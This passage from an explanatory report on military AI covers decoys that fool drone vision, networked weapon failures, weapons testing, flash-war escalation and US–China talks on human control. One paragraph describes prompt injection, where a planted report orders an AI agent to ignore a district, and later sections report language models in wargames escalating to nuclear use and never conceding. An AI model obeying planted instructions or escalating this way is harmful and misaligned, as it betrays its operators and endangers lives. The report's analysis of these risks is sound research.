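| Decoys and camouflage | Attacks a dummy, or ignores a real vehicle | Comparing sensors that measure different things | An elaborate decoy can fool several sensors |
| False signals | Maps a unit that isn't there, or steers by a false position | Authenticating friendly messages, and checking other signals against a second source | Authentication can't show whether an enemy's radio call is honest |
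| Corrupted data | Calculates correctly from wrong inputs | Recording where data came from and who changed it | An authentic record can still be wrong |
| Lost links | Carries on with old orders and an old picture | Spare links, and rules for when all of them fail | The rules can't cover every situation |

### Striped trucks and fake radio calls

In 2026 Russian forces in Ukraine began painting trucks with bold black and white stripes to confuse the software in Ukrainian drones, although the stripes make the trucks easier for people to spot than green ones. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas, explains in RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks* that a striped truck no longer looks like the pictures used to train the software. The software may then mistake the truck for something else. It may also give the label "truck" a score too low to permit an attack, according to Business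 Standard's *Russia's plan to 'dazzle' AI drones, algorithms to protect ground systems*.

Developers can retrain the software on thousands of pictures of striped trucks, but the Russians can then change the paint, and a truck with a swirling pattern has already appeared. Infobae's *Cómo esconderse de los drones asesinos* (2026), a reprint from The Economist, predicts that any one pattern will probably help only for a while. Neither side appears to have published how many striped trucks survived, so the paint is only weak evidence that stripes defeat machine vision, though it is good evidence that Russian units worry about it.

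Retraining can also endanger civilians. Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that software trained on military buses shouldn't also learn to detect school buses. A program retrained to classify more oddly painted trucks as military is more likely to misclassify a civilian truck.

In a 2017 laboratory experiment, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made a plastic turtle whose shell pattern led a computer to classify it as a rifle. Such patterns exploit quirks of a particular program, so they are easiest to design if you can test that program repeatedly. An enemy who captures a drone may be able to run those tests.

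False signals can deceive people as well as machines. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) describes a fake radio call that Maurin made from a command post at Pokrovsk in eastern Ukraine on the night of 5 January 2025, knowing that Russian forces were listening. A call like this could cause software that turns intercepted calls into map symbols to show a unit in the wrong place. Senator Gallego warned that an enemy may also want a weapon to hit the wrong target.

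Data can be corrupted by accident. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) lists blur, pixelation and noise among the effects of a damaged sensor. Someone with access to the right computer could do more harm by moving a no-strike site a kilometre on the map or adding wrongly labelled pictures to a training set. The software would still run normally. A log of changes helps investigators trace an altered entry, and testing a retrained model on a protected set of pictures can show whether it has become worse. Neither safeguard would have helped at Minab, where the entry was authentic but old.

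### Recent evidence on recognition models and agents

Recent studies suggest that good results under familiar conditions are a poor guide to results elsewhere. *SULAND v2* (2026) compares programs that look for two types of landmine in pictures from drones and ground robots. The programs ranked differently on pictures unlike their training data. Larger models didn't consistently keep more of their accuracy than smaller ones, so a military can't solve the problem just by buying a bigger model.

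Underwater listening has a similar problem. Researchers often train and test recognition systems on recordings from a single sea trial, or change only one condition at a time, according to *Heterogeneous 2D/1D Signal Representation Fusion for Underwater Acoustic Modulation Recognition* (2026). A navy trying to recognise a foreign transmitter usually has no earlier recordings from the area, and several conditions may differ at once.

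Operators in the field also have trouble telling how accurate a program still is, because nobody is there to label each object correctly. They can estimate accuracy from the program's own outputs, but *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) finds that these estimates tend to be too high when conditions change. For example, a detector could appear 90% accurate over a snowy valley while getting only 60% of its labels right. The paper proposes comparing the detector's outputs with the mix of labels in its training data, and reports much better estimates. That comparison may help less if an enemy changes the mix of objects in the field, perhaps by setting out fifty decoys.

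Another defence is software that raises an alarm when conditions are unfamiliar. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) argues that developers should judge this software by its speed as well as its accuracy. If the software takes 30 seconds to detect a change, a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour travels about 830 metres in that time.

Someone also has to run the monitor. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a Government Accountability Office survey of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the projects in operations. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The sample is small and some projects were at an early stage, but these officials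 should know whether their projects will be monitored.

Much less public evidence exists about AI agents. An agent reads text and acts on it, so an enemy can hide instructions in a document or message that the agent is likely to read. Security researchers call this prompt injection. An agent searching for missile launchers might, for instance, read a planted report containing an order to ignore one district, and obey it as if it came from its user. Filters miss some of these instructions, but developers can also limit which tools an agent may use and require a person to approve important steps. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a test of Agent Network against this kind of attack. The Air Force's DASH 3 experiment provides little evidence about such attacks, because the language models there worked from a small, verified set of documents.

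### What a network adds

When a lone air-defence battery misidentifies a friendly jet, as a Patriot did in 2003, it endangers only aircraft within its own range, but a network can spread the same error to every launcher.

A false report can become more convincing as it passes through a network. Suppose that 1% of the trucks in a valley are missile launchers, and that a drone is ten times as likely to report "launcher" when it sees a real one as when it sees another truck. One report raises the probability from 1% to about 9%, and three independent reports raise it to about 91%. Now suppose drone A makes a mistake, and drones B and C pass its report on. If the receiving software counts the three messages as three independent sightings, it will also calculate about 91%, although only one drone has looked at the truck.

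Engineers usually label every report with its original sensor and time so that software counts each sighting only once. If those labels are missing, they can combine estimates using cautious methods that don't become more certain when the same information arrives twice. However, these methods also make less use of independent reports.

Averaging has a similar weakness. In the earlier example of three drones in a line, C started with an estimate of 180 metres and the group settled on 130. If a fault or an enemy makes C keep sending 180 and ignore its neighbours, A and B will move towards 180. After 20 rounds both are within about 6 metres of it, and the drones' agreement looks like confirmation. Each drone could discard the highest and lowest estimates it receives, but this works only if it has enough neighbours. B has two, so it would be left with only its own estimate.

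Identical software also creates a risk that many drones will make the same mistake at once. Suppose 20 drones approach a decoy, and their software mistakes that kind of decoy for a tank 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, one drone on average attacks the decoy, and the chance that all 20 attack it is almost zero. If every drone runs the same program and receives nearly the same image, usually none of them attacks, but 5% of the time all 20 do. Both cases waste one drone on average, so a test report that gives only the average would not show the difference.

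A shared fault can stop a whole group of networked weapons without any enemy interference, as a Navy test showed in May 2025. The Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats when boats running Anduril's software rejected their inputs and automatically idled, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* Crews towed them to shore overnight, finishing at 9 a.m. Idling is sensible for a single malfunctioning boat on an empty sea, but the group of drifting boats was a hazard to other vessels in the exercise. Using different software on some vehicles, or updating only a few at a time, limits this kind of failure but takes more work.

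Some failures appear only when vehicles interact. In June 2025, another Navy boat switched into autonomous mode while a crewed boat was towing it. According to Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026), an extract from Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven, the software was programmed to stay 80 metres from every other object. The drone couldn't move that far from the towboat because the two were tied together, so it sped up, slowed down and swerved until the towboat capsized and threw its captain into the water. He escaped serious injury. An operator had switched off the safety lock by mistake, and the boats later got a physical button to prevent a repeat.

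The larger a group of networked weapons, the more ways its members can interact. Suppose 12 boats guard a line, each with a rule to take the place of any neighbour that falls silent. If the enemy jams one boat's radio, the boats on both sides leave their posts to cover for it and open two new gaps. The rule works when a boat has sunk, but here the jammed boat is still in place and needs no cover. Testing a single boat wouldn't reveal this problem because a boat with no neighbours never uses the rule.

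Networked weapons may also share one link to their operators. In August 2025, a worldwide outage of SpaceX's Starlink satellite service left two dozen Navy drone boats drifting off California for almost an hour. Marine Link's *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon's Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that in tests that April, Starlink had struggled to carry the data needed to control many vehicles at once. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, considers the risk worth taking because the service is cheap and available almost everywhere. Those are good reasons to use Starlink, but they don't justify relying on it alone.

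### How many tests are enough?

Suppose a weapon fails with probability $p$ on each trial. The chance that it gets through $n$ independent trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. If testers want 95% confidence that the true rate is below $p$, they need enough clean trials to push this chance down to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because $\ln 0.05$ is very close to $-3$ and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ for small $p$.

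| Failure rate that testers want to rule out | Trials needed, all without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

At ten flights a day, 3,000 flights take 300 days. If the weapon fails once, the testers need about 4,700 flights to support the same claim. A flight by a swarm of 50 drones counts as one trial rather than 50, because the drones fly in the same weather, face the same opponent and may share software. Even a rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean about ten failures in 10,000 launches.

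Simulation can supply thousands of trials overnight, but only of situations that programmers thought to include. Estimating a failure rate from tests also assumes that the weapon will meet the same range of conditions in war. After 3,000 runs against green trucks without a failure, testers still know very little about how the weapon will handle striped ones, and an enemy has good reason to look for conditions the tests left out. Testers can hire a team to act as the enemy and try to defeat the weapon. This finds weaknesses that repeated runs miss, but it doesn't produce a failure rate that would hold against a cleverer opponent.

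### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation is the Pentagon's independent check on new weapons. Congress created it in 1983 after scandals over poorly tested weapons, according to a letter from Senator Warren's office (2026). On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 30 civilian and 15 military posts. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), says a review found redundant and non-essential work that slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. It also says the reorganization will save more than $300 million a year.

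Sources differ on the size of the cut. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists 89 civilian posts before the order, 30 just after it and 45 in January 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) gives 126 authorised posts before the order. The number of weapon programmes on the office's oversight list also fell, from 265 to 173, partly because some had finished testing or ended. Based on GAO's staffing figures, there were about three programmes per civilian post before the order, nearly six just after it and about four in January 2026.

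Staff told GAO that they now had to cover programmes outside their expertise. Military Times reports particular gaps in electronic warfare, which includes jamming and false signals. The office was also overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 fast-track programmes, and its staff feared that the military services might use the fast track to avoid some required tests. GAO concluded that weapons were more likely to reach troops with undocumented flaws, but it didn't report a case of this happening.

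Hegseth defended taking such risks in a November 2025 speech, saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." A drone that arrives five years late can't protect anyone until then, and troops can often work around a flaw they know about, though not one that nobody has found. Mark Cancian, who once worked with the office from inside the Pentagon, said in t3n's *Auf die Hälfte reduziert* that weapons wouldn't suddenly become ineffective, but that some problems might go unnoticed until combat.

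By the end of July 2026 the office had also removed its unclassified annual reports from public view. A defence official said that adversaries could use AI to compile profiles of American weaknesses from the reports, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). That concern is reasonable for new findings but less convincing for reports that had been online for years, which foreign intelligence services could already have saved. Critics quoted in the article see the removal as a way to avoid scrutiny.

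### When a network is harder to fool

Supporters of networked weapons can reply that one operator watching one camera is easy to deceive too. A plywood tank may look real on video, but it has no warm engine, leaves no fresh tracks and may look flat to a second drone viewing it from the side. Fixing all of these flaws at once makes a decoy much more expensive. A striped truck may also look much the same as a green one on a thermal camera.

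The reply holds if the sensors measure different things and don't share their errors, the links work, and the software can identify which reports come from separate sightings. Analyzing one signal in more ways isn't enough. The underwater system described earlier combines two representations of the same sound, which can make recognition more reliable, but a convincing fake sound would appear in both. Twenty identical drones with the same camera and program meet none of these conditions, and a person who notices the stripes may well do better than all of them.

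Combining sensors still leaves a trade-off between missed targets and false alerts, and an enemy can exploit either side of it. If all the sensors must agree, a real truck can escape by fooling one of them, but if one sensor is enough, a decoy needs to fool only one. A military can vary the rule by place, for example by requiring agreement near a town and accepting a single sensor over the open sea, though the enemy will try to work out which rule applies. When sensors disagree, a person can look into why if there is time.

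## Could faster machine decisions start or widen a US–China war?

In peacetime tests, the US Navy's drone boats behaved in ways their designers had not expected. In a crisis between the United States and China, each side's weapons would also react to the other's, and neither side could have tested the two networks together. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who later worked at the Pentagon, warns that such interactions could lead to a "flash war", in which automated forces escalate a fight faster than leaders can intervene.

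A US–China war could start by accident, for example if a software fault fired a missile. It could also start inadvertently, if one side did something on purpose and provoked a much stronger reaction than it expected. Neither is known to have happened between two automated forces, so the evidence comes from analogies and simulations.

### From flash crashes to flash wars

Scharre compares the danger to that of automated stock trading. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and then mostly recovered within the hour. The University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law puts the losses at about $1 trillion and says that unexpected behaviour by trading algorithms made the crash worse. Regulators responded with circuit breakers, which pause trading in a stock if its price moves too quickly. Scharre pointed out in Foreign Policy (2018) that battlefields have no such fail-safe.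 Militaries also cannot undo the sinking of a ship the way a stock exchange can cancel some trades.

Suppose an American and a Chinese drone boat meet in the South China Sea, and each side's software takes five seconds to react.

| Time | What happens | The rule behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The Chinese boat points its targeting radar at the American boat | Measure the distance to anything nearby |
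| 5 seconds | The American boat jams the radar | Jam any targeting radar |
| 10 seconds | The Chinese boat opens fire | Treat jamming as the start of an attack |
| 15 seconds | Two more American boats fire back | Defend every boat in the group |
| 20 seconds | Chinese aerial drones attack all three American boats | Attack any group that has fired |
| 25 seconds | The Americans launch a missile at the crewed ship that controls the drones | Attack the source of the drones |

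After 25 seconds, a missile is on its way to a crewed ship. Each rule looks reasonable by itself, and no software has malfunctioned. An officer who needs two minutes to understand the first radar contact can't intervene in time. If the American rules required a person to approve the last attack, the fight could stop before anyone died, though the Americans might lose three boats.

The argument is weaker for large attacks over long distances, because faster software does not remove the time needed for preparation and travel. Aircraft must be fuelled before they can launch, and a missile flying at 300 metres a second needs about five and a half minutes to cover 100 kilometres. Leaders would have some time to stop the fighting from spreading if they heard about the first shots and their forces could receive an order to stop. Forces already within range of each other have much less time, and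 jamming and hacking can take effect almost immediately.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* surveys the flash-war argument and some slower dangers. For example, governments might misjudge how much AI has changed the balance of power, or planners might rely on brittle software whose reasoning they can't inspect.

Planning software could also widen a war that people had started. China's DF-26 missile can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. Suppose an American program puts DF-26 launchers near the top of a target list because they threaten aircraft carriers. The program identifies the launchers correctly but can't determine which warheads they carry. If China lost twenty launchers in one night, its leaders might conclude that the United States was trying to destroy their nuclear forces. A planner could foresee this and take some launchers off the list, but only if there were time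 to consider more than whether each target is valid.

### When does it pay to delegate?

Armed forces may hand decisions to machines even if they would prefer not to. Scharre told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that armed forces have to go faster to keep up. His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, said that Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, had asked how the United States would respond if its competitors used "Terminators" that made bad decisions but made them faster.

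A simple game shows when this pressure leads to a race. The United States and China each choose whether to keep human approval for attacks or to delegate them to machines. If both keep approval, both score 0. If only one delegates, it gains $a$ from being faster and the other side loses $s$. Delegation also creates a risk of accidental war, which lowers each side's score by $r_1$ if one delegates and $r_2$ if both do.

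| | China keeps approval | China delegates |
|---|---|---|
| US keeps approval | Both score 0 | US: $-s - r_1$; China: $a - r_1$ |
| US delegates | US: $a - r_1$; China: $-s - r_1$ | Both score $-r_2$ |

A side does better by delegating when $a > r_1$ if the other side keeps human approval, and when $s > r_2 - r_1$ if the other side delegates. In the next table, $a$ and $s$ are always 4, and only the harm from accidents changes.

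| $r_1$ | $r_2$ | Score for delegating alone | Score for keeping approval alone | Score if both delegate | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | −5 | −3 | Both delegate |
| 5 | 8 | −1 | −9 | −8 | Each does what it expects the other to do |
| 1 | 8 | 3 | −5 | −8 | One delegates and the other holds back |
| 5 | 12 | −1 | −9 | −12 | Neither delegates |

Only the first row produces a race. Each side does better by delegating whatever the other does, yet both end up with −3 when they could have had 0. (Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.)

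With $r_1 = 5$ and $r_2 = 8$, both sides would prefer to keep human approval, but each fears being the only one to do so. Delegating becomes the better choice once a side thinks the other is more than 50% likely to delegate. A false rumour about a Chinese swarm could therefore change American policy. With $r_1 = 1$ and $r_2 = 8$, each side wants to delegate first and make the other hold back, which is dangerous if both try at once.

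Nobody has measured these payoffs, and they probably differ from task to task. Automatic guns that defend ships give a large advantage and carry little risk of starting a war, because they shoot at missiles and other objects close to the ship. Both navies have such guns, and neither has much reason to give them up. Letting software attack crewed ships is much riskier. For nuclear weapons, an accident would be so disastrous that both countries are probably in the last row. In an interview with Carnegie Council, Scharre and his host caution against applying the idea of an arms race to AI without qualification, and the game supports their caution.

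Leaders act on their beliefs about risk, which may be wrong. A general who wrongly believes that the software almost never fails will behave as if the first row applied. A country that cuts back on weapons testing is more likely to make this mistake.

### A wargame with autonomous forces

For *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Wong, Yurchak and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, ran a wargame in which human players commanded forces that included autonomous systems. The systems' speed led to inadvertent escalation. Players also gave their systems more or less autonomy during the conflict to signal how determined they were.

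Survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz, cited in Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), suggest that nuclear threats can be more credible when an automated system backs them, because people have less control over whether to carry them out. This gives leaders another reason to delegate decisions to machines, but a leader who does so to win a confrontation might then be unable to stop an attack.

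Wong and colleagues expect machines to be worse than people at understanding an opponent's signals, especially signs of de-escalation. A ship's captain might switch off a radar and turn away slowly to show that the ship won't attack, but software that classifies every ship within range as a threat would not recognize this signal.

The game is good evidence that inadvertent escalation can happen but weak evidence of how likely it is. It was exploratory, and its designers had to decide how machines that didn't exist yet would behave. The players also knew nobody would die. A separate RAND study by Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020), *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, adapted a commercial board game to see how remotely operated and autonomous vehicles would fight in company-sized battles. It didn't test whether such vehicles make war more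 likely.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have also tested language models in war games. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues tested five models in games where they controlled eight invented nations. The models tended to escalate, often suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional US–China crisis without nuclear options. The models and the experts agreed on much of the general approach, but the models could be more aggressive, and their choices shifted with the details of the scenario. Both studies used models that are now old.

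Payne's study used three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, to play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played itself once. Every turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and secretly chose what they would actually do, from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more forceful one, and revealed the accident only to the side whose action had changed.

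Payne reports the results as percentages. Each model filled a leader's role 14 times, so the percentages correspond to the following counts.

| Model | Reached tactical nuclear use | Reached threats of a strategic nuclear strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2 |

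Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars came from accidents, though the model had already chosen extreme actions. Gemini deliberately chose its only all-out war. The models differed by only a few games, too few to show reliably which is safest.

GPT-5.2 seemed to escalate much more often under a deadline. It reached tactical nuclear use in one of its six open-ended roles and all eight roles with a deadline. Payne warns that the deadline games also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference. Even so, a military that tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended games would have badly misjudged how it behaves under time pressure.

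The models also made no concessions in any of the 21 games, although eight of their 30 options were concessions, ranging from a minimal one to complete surrender. The mildest action any model chose was to return to the starting line, which accounted for 6.9% of choices. After one side made a nuclear threat or used a nuclear weapon, its opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

The game probably encouraged some of this aggression, because it had winners and losers, and in some scenarios the leader was told that the opportunity might not come again. A model may have been playing to win, and there is no sign that it would give a real president the same advice.

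A larger test in August 2026, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), measured whether models answer consistently. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the researchers varied the country and wording to produce 9,514 prompts. Eight American and Chinese models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Seven of the eight models chose these options most often when advising North Korea.

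All five answers matched on only 43% of the escalation prompts. Jensen and colleagues had set the models to vary their output somewhat and shuffled the order of the options each time. A less variable setting might raise the figure without improving the advice. Still, a staff officer who asked such a model once would not know that asking again might produce a different recommendation.

Actual nuclear use was rare in this test. Gemini chose it most often, in 1.9% of its answers. At that rate, a model would use nuclear weapons at least once in about a third of 20-turn games, if each turn were independent. Payne's rates of 64% to 86% are much higher, so the number of turns explains only part of the difference. The rest may come from the pressure of his scenarios, the different models, or the way each turn built on earlier ones.

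Users can also make the models less aggressive. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two simple, non-technical changes to an earlier wargame greatly reduced escalation. If set-up matters this much, a careless one could also increase escalation.

None of the language-model studies tests a flash war, because answering faster gave no model an advantage. The models in Rivera's and Payne's studies also made their countries' decisions, whereas a commander using Maven can reject its suggestions. The experiments are more useful as a warning about relying on models for advice. If a model's list of options never includes a concession, a president who relies on that list may not consider one, even if every option on it is sound.

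### Could machines make war less likely?

Countries often react less strongly to losing a machine than to losing people. On 20 June 2019, Iran shot down a US Navy surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump approved strikes in response, then called them off, saying that an estimated 150 deaths would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. That December, a rocket attack in Iraq killed an American contractor. Two days later, the United States bombed the Iran-backed militia it blamed for the attack. After a crowd attacked the US embassy in Baghdad, the United States killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani.

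The United States and China have had a similar pair of incidents. In April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 American crew members for 11 days. In December 2016, a Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone, and China returned it within a week.

These cases support the idea that uncrewed vehicles give leaders more room to back down, but the leaders also had other reasons for their choices. No drone fired back or called in other weapons in any of these cases.

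Leaders can also become more willing to take risks when they stand to lose machines rather than soldiers. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) argue that replacing soldiers with autonomous weapons makes it politically easier to start a war. They expect countries of similar strength to fight more low-intensity conflicts, any of which could grow. If, for example, using drones made each incident half as likely to lead to war but tripled the number of incidents, the total risk of war would rise by about half.

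Better information is a stronger argument for machines. The crew of the USS Vincennes would probably not have shot down the Iranian airliner if they had trusted the ship's computer. Fast software can also give people more time to decide. If a missile is a minute away and software identifies it in 10 seconds instead of 40, an officer has 50 seconds left instead of 20, unless the military uses the saved time to fire sooner.

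### The officer who doubted the computer

The best-known example of useful human doubt comes from the Soviet Union. On 26 September 1983, its early-warning satellites reported the launch of one American nuclear missile and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He thought a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new satellite system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the alarm.

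Petrov's doubt also makes sense mathematically. Suppose the chance of an American attack on a given night was 1 in 10,000, and the satellites would detect any attack but also raised a false alarm on one night in 1,000. By the formula used earlier for detecting military vessels, only about 9% of alarms would signal a real attack.

A program could have done this calculation, and its designers could have made it wait for ground radar. They would have found it harder to foresee every way an alarm might look odd. Petrov noticed that the reported attack made no strategic sense, a check that nobody had built into the satellite system.

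Petrov's case alone can't show how often people would make the right choice. He did not have the authority to launch missiles, and his superiors might have recognised the false alarm themselves. Another officer might have passed the warning on as real. Petrov is famous because he was right, whereas the Vincennes crew were wrong to doubt their computer. His example is a good reason to keep a person in the nuclear chain of command, but it doesn't show that people generally have better judgement than machines.

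### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed countries have now made similar statements, and Israel and North Korea have not. The 2024 statement was easy for both sides to agree to because neither seems likely to gain from letting a machine launch nuclear weapons. The statement does not cover software that warns of an attack or recommends a response, so a leader could keep full control over the decision and still base it on a false alarm.

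Trump and Xi went on to discuss AI more broadly at their Washington summit in September 2026. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written as the meeting ended, reported that the summit had produced no formal AI agreement. Late on 25 September, the White House announced that the two countries would create a communication channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

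A channel like this couldn't stop a 25-second exchange between drone boats, but it might prevent the next one if someone in Washington could quickly tell Beijing that the boats had acted without orders. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked who would sit at each end. Officials would be of little help if they needed three hours to find out what their navy's software had done.

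After the two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. He also said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for the two countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but it doesn't mention military decisions.

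Even Bessent's version leaves a lot of room for autonomous weapons. A human is "involved" if a general orders a swarm to attack, even if the drones then choose every target. A single shot by a drone boat could start a flash war but may not count as a "major" action. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports promises of closer cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough.

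Ordinary military contacts may matter more in the short term because they connect the people who command ships and aircraft. Defence officials from the two countries discussed crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* calls this the working group's fourth meeting, while UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* calls it the first, perhaps because it was the first since the September summit. The Global Times article also reports that naval officers met in Shanghai later that month to review the rules for encounters at sea and in the air.

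Either side can stop answering these channels during a crisis, when they would be most useful. According to UA.News, Beijing suspended a military hotline in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023, but they have used it little since.

### Why delegation is hard to verify

A treaty on human control would be harder to verify than a treaty on missiles. Missile silos are large and take a long time to build, so satellites and inspectors can count them. But a single software setting may determine whether a drone needs human approval.

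| What inspectors could examine | What they might learn | How a country could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon | Whether it has a radio link and an abort command | Change the setting after the inspectors leave |
| The software | Whether it lets the weapon attack without approval | Load a different version later |
| A military exercise | Whether people approved attacks that day | Use different rules in war |
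| Reaction times | Whether the weapon responds too fast for a person to have approved | Add a short delay |
| Records of approvals | Who approved each attack, and when | Forge the records, or have someone approve everything unread |

Allowing another country to inspect a weapon's software is also risky, because the inspectors might learn how to deceive or jam the weapon. Governments could reduce this risk by sealing a copy of the software and opening it only after an incident, but they would still need a way to prove that the weapon had been running the same version.

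A country also can't easily prove that it keeps people in charge of its attacks. Even if the United States did so for every attack, Chinese planners might still assume that machines were deciding, since they couldn't see the person in charge. In the version of the game where each side does what it expects the other to do, that suspicion alone could lead both to delegate attack decisions to machines. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times, considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

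The two countries could start with rules about behaviour that both can see. For example, they could agree to keep armed uncrewed boats at least five kilometres from the other side's crewed ships. Each could check this by radar, without inspecting the other's software. They still couldn't tell who or what controlled the boats, but the distance would give people on both sides more time to react.

An agreement is more likely to last if each country can detect cheating quickly. In the version of the game that leads to a race, if the scores are yearly, a country that secretly delegates gains 3 points a year until the other side finds out and delegates too. After that, both lose 3 points a year. The cheater loses its entire gain by the end of year two if discovery takes one year, but not until the end of year 20 if discovery takes ten. If a boat broke the five-kilometre rule, radar would reveal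 it within minutes.
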